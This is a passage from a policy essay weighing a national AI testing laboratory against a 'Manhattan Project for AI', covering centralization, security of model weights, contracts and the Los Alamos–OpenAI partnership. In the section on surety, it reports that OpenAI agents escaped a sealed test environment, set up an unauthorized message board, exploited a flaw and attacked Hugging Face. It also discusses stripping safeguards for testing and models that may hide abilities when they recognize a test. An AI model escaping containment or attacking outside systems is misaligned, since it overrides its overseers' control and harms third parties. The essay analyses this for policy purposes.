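| Competing US developers | One, in the extreme version | As many as the market supports |
| Finished when | AGI exists | Never, because new models keep arriving |

The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, because a test could show whether the bomb worked. The commission's goal for AI is ambiguous. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, but then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A model might meet the first standard well before the second, so project leaders could declare success early, or continue indefinitely because the model still fell short on some task.

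A testing laboratory doesn't have this problem, but it also has no single big success to show Congress. It needs a steady budget for work that mostly produces reports.

Some of the designs from the previous section fall between a national laboratory and a Manhattan Project. Hammond wanted the government to build some models as well as test them, and Los Alamos wants to build its own using weapons data, but neither plan would replace the AI companies.

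### Los Alamos did both jobs

Supporters of a testing laboratory have an awkward favorite example in Los Alamos, where the government designed the atomic bomb. From 1943 to 1945 it closely matched what the commission's phrase calls to mind, with one customer, one product and a staff who believed they were racing an enemy. The Army ran the larger project under General Leslie Groves. According to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, his organization built what amounted to whole cities at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years.

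The testing proposals borrow mainly from a period long after the Manhattan Project, when Los Alamos scientists had to assess nuclear weapons without detonating them. The laboratory's rivalry with Livermore is also worth copying because each laboratory reviews the other's work, a check that a single national AI project would lack.

The wartime period left some useful arrangements, including the contracts that let the laboratories hire outside the civil service. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) traces the Department of Energy back through the Atomic Energy Commission to the Manhattan Project. He thinks AI policy could benefit from some of the institutions that survive. This seems right, and agreeing with it doesn't require supporting another crash program.

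Those who want a Manhattan Project for AI may also have the history wrong. The bomb took about three years to build, but The National Interest (2025) describes it as the result of decades of publicly funded, open science that the United States shared with close allies, above all Britain. A program that copied only the secrecy and the deadline would leave out much of what made the original succeed.

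The association with nuclear weapons is a drawback even for a laboratory that only tests AI. A Chinese official who reads that Los Alamos is working on frontier AI has little reason to assume the work is defensive. This is another small argument for putting the main laboratory in the Commerce Department and giving the weapons laboratories a supporting role.

### Why centralize at all?

Security is the most practical reason to centralize frontier AI development. RAND's scale for protecting model weights has five levels. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while stopping a hostile state takes the fourth or fifth. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no company had reached even the third. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND's finding that keeping out determined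 states may be impossible without government help.

A single project could also slow down more easily. A company that delays a model to fix a safety problem may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, but a single American developer would have no domestic competitors. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures for AI policy. They rate the risk that criminals or terrorists misuse AI as low under a US national project and high if the government mostly leaves companies alone, since a central project could apply safeguards everywhere and keep its models from spreading.

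Some writers also question who should have this much power. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, former US ambassador to NATO Ivo Daalder points out that no private company may own a nuclear weapon, and asks why companies may build something that one of their own chief executives compares to weaponizable nuclear material. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Gibbons argues that a US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, at least faces elections, impeachment and officers who may refuse an illegal order, while the head of an AI company who decides to release a dangerous model faces investors instead.

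These are serious arguments, but not all of them support a state project. RAND argued that companies need the government's help with security, which doesn't require government ownership. Officials could share intelligence on hackers, vet staff and help design data centers while the companies kept their models. Gibbons concludes that oversight and regulation should apply to everyone involved, which also stops well short of nationalization. Of the benefits, the ability to slow down depends most on having a single project, but it is worth less if the project exists to win a race.

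### How rivals might react

The best-known objection to a Manhattan Project for AI is that it would provoke the countries it was meant to beat. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that China would have strong reasons to intervene if it believed the United States was about to build an AI that could secure lasting American military dominance. It could steal the model, sabotage the training run with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data center. The United States would have the same reasons to interfere with a Chinese project. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

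If they are right, a huge, public national project is close to the worst choice, because it reveals the goal and gives rivals an obvious target. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* draws a similar lesson from the nuclear arms race. The bomb gave the United States enormous influence, but the race that followed led to the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy thought had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in nuclear war.

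Barnett and Scher think such a standoff is stable only if countries can see and disrupt each other's progress. Security at the major AI projects would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign governments, which is an odd goal. This requirement also conflicts with the main argument for centralization. If a project made its weights nearly impossible to steal, its rivals would also be unable to see its progress and might assume the worst. Nobody knows how governments would behave in that situation, and Barnett and Scher call thinking on the subject "nascent".

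A testing laboratory is less provocative than a Manhattan Project because it does not give the United States a new and more powerful model. But a laboratory that held copies of several companies' best models would be an especially attractive target for theft, which is a good reason to keep as few model weights as possible, for as short a time as possible.

Rivals' reactions also affect the argument about slowing down. A central project would end the race between American companies, but the race between countries would continue, perhaps faster. Americans have overestimated rivals in such races before. The scientists who urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic program feared a German bomb, but Germany had decided against a full-scale effort by the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos opened. In the late 1950s the United States rushed to build long-range missiles to close a "missile gap" with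 the Soviet Union, which turned out to have very few.

Neither mistake proves that China isn't racing toward AGI now. The introduction to the commission's summary lists AI with batteries, aircraft and robotics among the industries in which China wants to lead. A policy of dominating many industries is different from a crash program for AGI, and an American project on the commission's scale should rest on much better evidence that such a program exists. A testing laboratory could help by regularly testing Chinese models, which would give officials some idea of how far behind or ahead China is.

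### Cost, law and people

The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of US economic output at its peak, which would be roughly $120 billion a year today. Even that may not cover the cost of later AI models. Belfield expected the cost of a training run, and of the computers it runs on, to rise about tenfold with each model generation. He estimated that the computers for a GPT-4-class model cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and that those for a model three generations later would cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

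Costs this high can be used to argue for or against public funding. In 2024 they seemed like a reason for governments to step in, because only a few companies could hope to pay them. But those companies included Microsoft and OpenAI, which had already discussed building a $100 billion computer, and taxpayers have less reason to fund something that investors will pay for. If costs eventually exceed what companies can afford, the case for public funding will be stronger again.

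The legal basis for a Manhattan Project for AI would be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to accept national defense contracts and control how scarce materials and services are distributed. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the government could use the law to create a single project without formally nationalizing any company, by claiming so much of the country's computing power that no one else could train a frontier model. A literal reading of the law seems to allow this, but it is disputed whether the plan would survive without approval from Congress or the courts, and the companies would sue.

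The government would also have to persuade researchers to take part, because it could not force them to stay even if it took over their companies. In 1943 most of the physicists it needed worked at universities and thought they were helping to defeat Hitler. Today's best AI researchers work for a few companies. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, writes in the Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that nearly all the leading teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

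Laye also describes a workshop on the government's future role, in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy brought together six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. They saw advantages in government leadership, particularly for security, but doubted that the government could manage AI development directly as it had managed the big Cold War projects. Laye goes further and calls a second Manhattan Project "not feasible". A workshop of eleven people is not strong evidence, but their reasons are hard to dismiss. There was no private atomic industry when the first project began, so the Army could build one to suit its needs, whereas an AI project would start by taking apart an industry that already works.

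### Too much power in one place

Barnett and Scher rate a national project as having a high risk of losing control of the AI, of war, and of a lasting bad political order. The last risk includes someone inside the project using it to seize power. Both favor an international halt to frontier AI, so they are not neutral, but they also rate the current approach badly.

AGI could help a president seize power by weakening the limits Gibbons mentions, which depend on people, such as officers who refuse an order. An AI able to do those people's jobs might not refuse, and a president with sole control of it would need far fewer of them. No single person has that advantage while several companies own competitive models. Moving the decision from a few chief executives to one president would give it more democratic legitimacy but also remove some of the remaining checks.

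The government would not necessarily be the more careful developer, either. In the same *War on the Rocks* essay, Gibbons describes how Anthropic lost its Defense Department contract after refusing to drop limits that the department wanted removed on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department also labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a step that courts have found unlawful. Under a single state project, there would have been no separate company to object, and probably no lawsuit.

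Secrecy would make it even harder to object. An article in Common Dreams arguing against a second Manhattan Project describes how wartime secrecy suppressed dissent among the atomic scientists. In July 1945, about 70 of them signed a petition by Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the project, asking President Truman to hold back from using the bomb against Japan, but it never reached him.

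### Could safeguards fix it?

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could centralize AI less dangerously, without taking a position on whether it should. Her seven proposals are the most detailed reply to the objections above. The first is to get bad news to the people in charge quickly.

Technical staff would have to report on their models every few months, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and each time the project increased its "effective compute" by a set factor. This measure of training counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and companies already use it in their own safety rules. OpenAI tests after every doubling, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, an alert system that intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the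 time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

Unlike Leo Szilard and his colleagues on the Manhattan Project, laboratory employees who disagreed with their managers would have a formal channel for complaints. Someone else would speak for them so that they could stay anonymous, and the channel would have to settle complaints rather than just record them.

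Other proposals set out ways to halt the project. Engineers as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project could move to its next stage only after its staff had made a positive case that it was safe. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to block a training run or refuse an AI system new permissions. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks would not be assessing their own work.

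The remaining three proposals are for the longer term. One group would track foreign AI programs and plan for crises, such as theft of the model weights or an attempted power grab inside the project. Another would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement to limit AI, perhaps using controls built into the chips. The board would also limit the share of the research done by AI systems.

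Any project of this kind should have most of these features. The board is the doubtful one, and everything else depends on it. Its members would have to say no to a president who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on winning a race, probably while intelligence reports indicated that China was close behind. Congress can give the board a legal veto but cannot make its members use it. Hastings-Woodhouse sensibly wants leaders to stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly if it proves too dangerous, but that is hard to combine with the commission's aim of "racing to and acquiring" the technology.

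Many of the listed measures would also work without a central project. While companies continued to build the models, a testing laboratory could evaluate them during training, keep risk assessment separate from development and send urgent warnings to the White House. The companies could set up the dissent channels themselves.

### Two less drastic models

Belfield would share the project among allies. In his plan, the United States, friendly democracies and companies such as NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI would jointly build very large data centers and train frontier models there. They would begin with a pilot and increase the investment if it went well. Later they would fold in the remaining private projects, and finally they would make agreements with adversaries.

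People often call this sort of plan a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that countries founded when particle accelerators became too expensive for any one of them. Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading, because CERN's work has little military use and frontier AI has a great deal. He prefers a comparison to the F-35 fighter, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds for a group of allies. Countries that paid more into the F-35 program got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. Belfield acknowledges that the program is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

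Giving allies a real say would make it harder for one president to misuse the project, a clear improvement on a purely American one. The plan would do less to ease rivalry with China. Belfield expects it to be less adversarial than a national project, but it would still exclude China, which would see most of the world's rich democracies combining to build the most powerful AI. More partners would also mean more people with access to the model weights. Belfield adds that his argument depends on AI continuing to improve mainly through more computing power, and would be much weaker if better algorithms made huge data centers unnecessary.

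Laye's model is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program in which the government helped companies develop COVID-19 vaccines in about a year but did not make the vaccines itself. For AI, Laye wants the government to define the goal, set benchmarks and tests, coordinate computing power, protect companies from spies and fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups. He was "certain" that this would produce an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold within a year. There was little evidence for this, and the government never tried the plan.

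Even so, Warp Speed is a better fit than the Manhattan Project for an industry in which companies already do the building. Laye's plan could also use more of Warp Speed's separation between production and review. Warp Speed's job was to get vaccines made quickly, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to review each one before the public could have it. A testing laboratory would do something like the agency's technical work, though most current proposals would give it no power to refuse approval.

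### How useful is the nuclear comparison?

Arguments for a Manhattan Project rely on AI being like nuclear weapons, and so do some arguments for a laboratory modeled on Los Alamos. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It covers lessons on the early development of a technology, international security, treaties and domestic safety rules. It concludes that such comparisons can inform policy even though critics are often right about the differences.

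A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, published in Russian by Minval Politika, describes several differences between nuclear technology and AI. Inspectors can track and account for nuclear material far better than the ingredients of AI. States built the bomb and still control it tightly, whereas companies build AI for profit and move faster than governments can regulate. AI has uses almost everywhere, while nuclear technology has fairly few. No single event has turned the abstract danger of AI into political action, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

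The point about tracking holds for model weights but not for chips. Weights are files, and a thief can copy them without anything going missing. The chips needed to train a frontier model are physical, expensive and hard to make. Belfield notes that each type of equipment on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government could therefore keep track of who is able to train a very large model, at least for now, though it would have much more trouble tracking who has a copy of one.

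Gibbons compares nuclear weapons and AI on what the Defense Department calls "surety", which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armies guard warheads and build locks into them, while AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. Unlike warheads, AI agents can also act on their own. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a task that its designers thought impossible. The agents set up an unauthorized message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked out that they needed to get outside to succeed. They found a security flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the information they wanted.

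This happened during a test, so it is directly relevant to a testing laboratory. The weapons laboratories are very good at keeping people out with guards and fences, but they have no special record of containing capable AI systems, which is a newer problem. Any laboratory that tested frontier agents would need to show that its containment worked before companies or the public had reason to trust it.

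The historian Adam Tooze argues more generally, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), that people reach for historical comparisons in uncertain times because the stories have reassuring endings. In the story of the nuclear arms race, for instance, the world survived and the West won. This is a fair warning about the Manhattan Project comparison, since politicians who use it think of the victory and seldom of the decades of danger that followed.

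Most of these criticisms weaken the case for a national project more than the case for a laboratory. The case for a national project rests on the assumption that AI is a weapon one country can build first and keep to itself. The case for a testing laboratory rests on a weaker assumption, that the government should employ people who understand a dangerous technology well enough to judge it without taking the maker's word. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international agreements. A domestic laboratory would fit those priorities.

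### Could a testing laboratory become a state project?

Congress already worries about federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) expanding beyond their original purpose, and a testing laboratory would have some of what a development project needs, including cleared staff, secure computers and perhaps copies of the best models. The Energy Department's laboratories also have their own reasons to build AI, for weapons science and the Genesis Mission.

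A national laboratory seems unlikely to drift into building frontier models, mostly because of the cost. The CAISI+ design called for at most 512 advanced chips. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions, and about as much electricity as a city of a million people. A laboratory could not spend that much without Congress noticing. But adapting an existing model is far cheaper. With a company's weights and a few hundred chips, a laboratory could retrain the model to hack foreign networks, for example, and an intelligence agency might well ask it to. This would not be a Manhattan Project, but it would break the understanding on which the company had shared its model.

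The greater danger is that the laboratory could suddenly be converted into a Manhattan Project. Suppose it found that an unreleased model could disable another country's air defenses. Senior officials would learn of the finding within hours, and some would want the model for the United States alone. The president might then invoke the Defense Production Act, and the laboratory would be the natural place for the new project because its staff already knew the model. A good testing program could thus help bring about the centralization many of its supporters want to avoid.

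Congress could guard against both by writing limits into the law that created the laboratory. It could forbid the laboratory to train any model above a fixed amount of computing, except for small research models, and forbid it to adapt a company's model for another agency. It could also require the laboratory to delete weights when a test ended. The existing limits on FFRDCs competing with private companies would help a little, but they do not cover models the government wants for its own use. To guard against a sudden conversion, Congress could specify that no emergency power overrides these limits. A president who wanted to convert the laboratory would then have to win a vote in Congress first, though a frightened Congress might agree within a week.

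The companies could also restrain the laboratory. As long as they lend their models voluntarily, they can stop if they suspect that it is becoming a competitor or an arm of the military. This gives the laboratory's managers a strong reason to stick to testing, and that reason would disappear if the law forced companies to hand over their models. Supporters of stronger oversight usually regard voluntary access as a weakness, and it does make dangerous models harder to catch.

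## How would government and companies work together in such a laboratory?

Most of the proposals let companies refuse to take part, so the terms of a partnership have to suit both sides. A company would provide the model and the engineers who know how to run it, while the government would provide classified information, such as weapons designs and intelligence about foreign hackers, and people with clearance to use it.

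Either the government or companies could supply the computers, since testing a finished model takes hundreds of chips rather than tens of thousands. But the government doesn't always have computers to spare. According to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026), the Department of Energy is turning to industry for more computing power for the Genesis Mission.

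Most staff would stay on their own employers' payrolls. Some of the company's employees would need security clearances, because laboratory scientists cannot discuss classified findings with anyone who lacks clearance. For example, if testers found that a model revealed a detail of warhead design and nobody at the company had clearance, the company would learn only that something was wrong and would have trouble fixing it.

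### The available contracts

The usual contract for joint work is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Congress created it in 1986 and extended it to contractor-run laboratories three years later. At Los Alamos, the operator would sign the agreement with the company, and the Department of Energy would have to approve it. The company may contribute money, people and equipment, but the laboratory may not pay the company.

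A user-facility agreement lets outsiders use a laboratory's large machines, such as particle accelerators and supercomputers, for their own research. The government can also buy a license or a service from a company under its normal procurement rules.

| | CRADA | User-facility agreement | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the research? | Laboratory and company together | Mainly the outside user | The government, with the company's product |
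| Who pays? | Each side covers its share | Nobody charges a user who publishes; others pay the full cost | The government |
| Who owns inventions? | Usually whichever side made them, and the government may use them free | Usually whichever side made them | The company keeps its product |
| Company's trade secrets | The laboratory may not disclose them | Safest under the paid version | The license sets the limits |
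| Results | Can stay confidential for up to five years | Public in the free version, private in the paid one | The government mostly decides |

For testing frontier models, the CRADA looks like the best fit. It offers five years of confidentiality, and a model will be out of date in two. Under the free version of a user-facility agreement, the results are meant to be published, which would be wrong if the test uncovered a recipe for a pathogen. The paid version would let a company keep an embarrassing result to itself. An agency could also buy a model to test it, but commercial licenses commonly forbid customers to reverse engineer a product or get around its safeguards. Red teams do that kind of work, so the agency would need to have those clauses removed.

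The order that created the Genesis Mission may make such deals quicker. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* explains that the order directs the Department of Energy to write standard agreements for cooperative research, data use and model sharing, along with policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. The order also requires the mission's shared platform to meet federal standards for classification, cybersecurity and supply chains. Standard terms would help smaller companies most, because they can't spend months negotiating with each laboratory. However, Carlton Fields' *Launching the Genesis Mission*, a law firm's note for clients, warns that taking part will probably bring expensive security obligations and limits on the ownership of intellectual property.

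So far most of the companies have signed only memorandums of understanding. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists memorandums with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, among others. Such a memorandum normally records an intention to work together, but it doesn't oblige a company to hand over a model.

### Papers and retrained models

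A company will want to review a laboratory's paper before publication in case it reveals a trade secret, and cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) usually allow this. The company could use the review to block findings it dislikes, so a reasonable clause might give it 30 days to identify specific secrets but no right to object to the conclusions. If the results are classified, the government decides who may read them, and the company may have to send someone with a security clearance to learn how its model performed.

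Ownership is harder to determine when the laboratory changes a company's model. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, advises companies in *White House Launches Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2025) to settle who has rights in "derivative" models before they share any data. Suppose Los Alamos retrains a company's model on the records of old nuclear tests. The company owned the original weights and the government owned the records, but the new weights derive from both. Models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, so the government could not safely give the new version to the company. It also could not pass the model to a competitor without giving away the company's work. The simplest solution is probably for the laboratory to keep the retrained model under license, use it only for agreed purposes and destroy it when the license ends.

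The weapons laboratories have worked around part of this problem among themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes how Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore, which each have data they cannot easily share, built a prototype by "federated learning". Each laboratory trained a copy of the model on its own data and sent out only the updated weights. Software averaged the three sets of weights and returned the result for another round. The three laboratories work for the same agency and signed one memorandum covering the exchange. A company outside the classified system could not join so easily, because the weights might reveal secrets.

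### Three levels of access

The simplest way to test a model is through the company's interface. The testers' program sends questions to the company's servers and records the answers, much as a customer's software would. This is enough to score a model on a set of questions, or to see whether a jailbreak works on the product the public will get.

Testing a model through the company's service has serious limits. The testers cannot always tell a refusal from a lack of ability, and the company might change the model between tests. The test questions also end up on the company's machines, so testers cannot use classified questions on an ordinary commercial service, and other questions could be spoiled if the company later trained on them. The risk to the company is fairly small. CSIS notes that hackers linked to China have used stolen API keys, the passwords that let one program use another company's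 service, to collect sensitive data. A thief with a laboratory's key could use an unreleased model, but only until the company canceled the key.

Testers learn more from a version without safeguards. Human specialists averaged 40 percent on the 200-question virology test described earlier. Suppose the ordinary model refuses 120 questions and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly, scoring 30 percent, while a version trained to answer everything gets 130 right, or 65 percent. (These figures are also invented.) The lower score shows what an ordinary customer can get from the model, while the higher one is closer to what a skilled jailbreaker could get, or a thief who retrained stolen weights. A laboratory that saw only the lower score would conclude that the model knew less than the specialists.

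The company can offer this version through the same interface, so the weights need not leave its building. But because it will help with almost anything, the company has to trust everyone who has a login, and trust the government to use it only for tests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on records, released after a lawsuit, in which the US military sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". The military may have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse questions about explosives, but a company that lends such a model for testing would want a contract that forbids the laboratory to pass it on for other work.

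Testers get the deepest access when the model's weights are on government machines. They can then ask classified questions without the company seeing them, and repeat a test on the same model a year later. They can retrain the model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. They can also examine its internal calculations as it runs, which may help show whether it is hiding an ability or behaving well only because it has recognized a test.

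A company that gives the laboratory its model's weights can no longer see how people use the model or withdraw it if something goes wrong, and the laboratory's staff may learn how it was built. The most serious risk is that somebody could steal the weights, and the company could not cancel them as it would a stolen password.

Hardware might eventually offer a compromise. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible security projects. The leaders ranked "confidential computing", which uses special areas of a chip to protect weights and data while the model runs, fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth. With such equipment, a laboratory could run secret questions on a model that its own staff could not copy. But unless the designers made exceptions, the staff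 also could not look inside the model, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons to have the weights.

It seems sensible to run most tests through the interface, with safeguards removed where the subject requires it. The laboratory would ask for model weights only when the questions were classified or the testers needed to retrain the model or study its internal workings. It would then have fewer weights to guard.

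### OpenAI at Los Alamos

OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos is the clearest public example of a company putting a leading model's weights inside a weapons laboratory. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install one of OpenAI's "o-series" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer that the three weapons laboratories would share.

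OpenAI also said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft, its main supplier of computing at the time, to install the model. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. On paper, this gave the company some say over the most sensitive uses. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much, because OpenAI could not monitor a classified machine the way it monitors its own servers.

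OpenAI's representatives brought the weights to the laboratory in May, in locked metal briefcases and accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026). The model was o3, which OpenAI had released to its customers the month before, so the laboratory received a very recent model, but too late for pre-deployment testing.

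Scientists at first used the system for many kinds of research. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3 there. Its planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". Scientists type questions at their desks, as they would in ChatGPT, and demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," Gary Grider, the laboratory's head of high-performance computing, told Vox. Another official hoped that AI could help find an explosive that does not go off when dropped, or cheaper ways to make weapon parts.

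The partnership was chiefly a way to use AI for research. OpenAI listed six main uses, from treating disease to studying the fundamental forces of physics. Testing the model was not one of them, though the work on biological guardrails may have included some. The two organizations already had some experience of testing from their earlier work on biological risks, and OpenAI said it expected the partnership to lead to more joint safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

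The case is an encouraging precedent for the logistics of a testing laboratory. A model was working on a classified network seven months after the announcement, and the company agreed to hand over the weights of a current product. Venado has about five times the maximum number of AI chips CAISI+ would need, so a machine of its size could run a large testing program if the weapons scientists would share it.

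The arrangement also makes it harder to keep models up to date, because someone has to carry each new one into the closed network that protects it. Vox was still describing o3 as the model on Venado in April 2026, and by June OpenAI was introducing GPT-5.6 Sol. An older model may still be useful for studying plutonium, but testing frontier models would mean bringing in a new one every few months.

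Venado's move to the classified network also cut off some unclassified research projects. Two new machines planned for Los Alamos should help. Mission will run weapon simulations and "frontier-scale AI models on a single platform", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Mission Newsletter* (2026), while Vision is for more open science. When Vox visited, the laboratory expected both to start work in summer 2026, but Bennet reported in July that full deployment would come in 2027 for Mission and 2028 for Vision. A civilian testing program that relied on borrowing a laboratory's computers could face similar delays.

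In December 2025, OpenAI and the Department of Energy signed a memorandum to explore further work together, including on the Genesis Mission (OpenAI, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*, 2025). The original announcements from OpenAI and Los Alamos did not state a price, the type of contract or who would own the results. Some of that secrecy is understandable for weapons work, but a laboratory that tested commercial models for the public should publish at least the outline of its contracts so that outsiders can judge what the company got in return.

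### Protecting what the laboratory holds

CSIS says partnerships like this one can strengthen American defense but also give hackers more places to attack. The nuclear secrets are on closed networks, but much of the other work with AI companies takes place on less restricted systems, where data passes between laboratories, universities and cloud providers with uneven security. As the laboratories become harder to break into, spies have more reason to target the least secure partner.

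Ordinary commercial spying could also be mistaken for preparation for an attack on nuclear weapons. A foreign hacker who wanted only a company's model might break into a system near the nuclear program. American officials, unable to tell what the hacker was after, might retaliate much more strongly than they would over a stolen trade secret. CSIS thinks this prospect could deter some attackers, but it could also turn a theft into an international crisis. The risk is probably small in any single case, but it is a reason to keep most commercial testing away from the weapons sites.

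CSIS has three recommendations. Congress should renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. The government should treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, so that they get faster warnings and help after an attack. And the American Science Cloud, a planned system for sharing laboratory data, should check the identity of everyone who joins and leave the most sensitive data in the laboratories. These precautions are sensible, but they mostly protect the network of partners around a laboratory and would do less to stop an insider from stealing a model's weights.

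To illustrate that danger, Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets for China's benefit, and North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies. Ordinary background checks cover criminal records and past employment. A government clearance investigation also covers debts, foreign contacts, drug use and more, to see whether someone might be open to bribery or blackmail. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs or using a few of the clearance checks without granting a formal clearance.

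The lighter version seems better for most company staff. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and about 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, according to a Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021. Many of them have presumably become citizens since, but requiring clearances for everyone who works closely with a frontier model would still shut out some of the people who understand it best. Limiting the number of people who can copy the weights would protect the model better and exclude fewer researchers.

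Using RAND's scale of security levels, Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company could use its own money to reach the third level in about a year and the fourth in two or three. They estimate that the fifth would take at least five years and need the government's help, because only the government can run classified sites or send counterintelligence officers after foreign spies. They call the Department of Energy's laboratories a natural starting point. But a site that guards warhead designs well may not meet the fifth level for AI, and a laboratory that opened in the next few years would have to operate below that level.

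### Who should pay for the security?

The partnership Gekker and colleagues propose could include secure data centers, joint research and direct subsidies. Government hackers could also attack a company's defenses using methods that private testers don't have, then report what they found. For this to work, the government would have to give the company useful advice without revealing its own hacking tools.

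Their principle on costs is that companies should not pay a disproportionate share for measures that mainly protect the country. A company has good reason to pay for security against thieves and competitors. Each further layer of security costs much more, and more of its benefit goes to everyone else. For example, if a company would willingly spend $40 million to protect a model from criminals, and keeping out a foreign state would cost another $100 million, the public would pay for much of that $100 million. The government could do this by funding shared facilities, giving tax breaks, or promising to buy from companies that reach a certain security level. It could also set the same minimum standard for every company, so that careful ones would not lose business to careless ones.

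The principle is fair but hard to apply. If the public pays for anything beyond a company's own commercial interest, the company has a reason to understate that interest. Some of these companies can also raise money more easily than Congress can appropriate it. Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, perhaps under a joint board of government and industry, which would help if the board could see the companies' real security budgets. They also want contracts that survive changes of administration. Successful partnerships of this kind have often run for more than 20 years.

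Some contributors to these proposals could profit from them. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them founded it and own shares. They disclose this prominently, and RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers with the disclosure attached. The case for government help with the highest level of security doesn't depend on trusting them, because no private company can do a government's counterintelligence work. Their claims about how much auditing a laboratory needs to buy call for more caution.

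For a testing laboratory, the government and the company could divide security costs fairly simply. The government would pay to secure the laboratory, since the tests are for the public's benefit, and the company would pay to secure its own offices and data centers. They would still disagree over who pays if someone steals the model's weights from the laboratory, because a model may be worth billions of dollars to its owner and no laboratory could cover such a loss from its budget. The contract would have to settle that question before the laboratory received the weights.

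### The grand bargain

*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), published in *Foreign Affairs*, proposes a larger exchange between government and AI companies that includes security. Buchanan and Collins both worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises AI companies, including Anthropic. They argue that American companies got ahead with little government help but now need things that only the government can provide or make easier to get.

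AI companies would need the government's help to get enough electricity. Anthropic estimates that AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power in the United States by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses, and companies cannot build that much without permits and power lines. They also need visas for foreign researchers and help guarding against spies. The companies, for their part, would explain their technology to officials, help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use it, and spend more time on voluntary safety tests with CAISI and other agencies.

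A laboratory could carry out only part of this bargain, because it has no control over visas or power lines. It could give companies access to classified knowledge and a secure place to test, and they could give it models and engineers. This smaller exchange might be easier to sustain, because each side would see the benefit within months. It would also keep testing separate from military adoption, which gets more attention in the full bargain and which some companies and their employees dislike.

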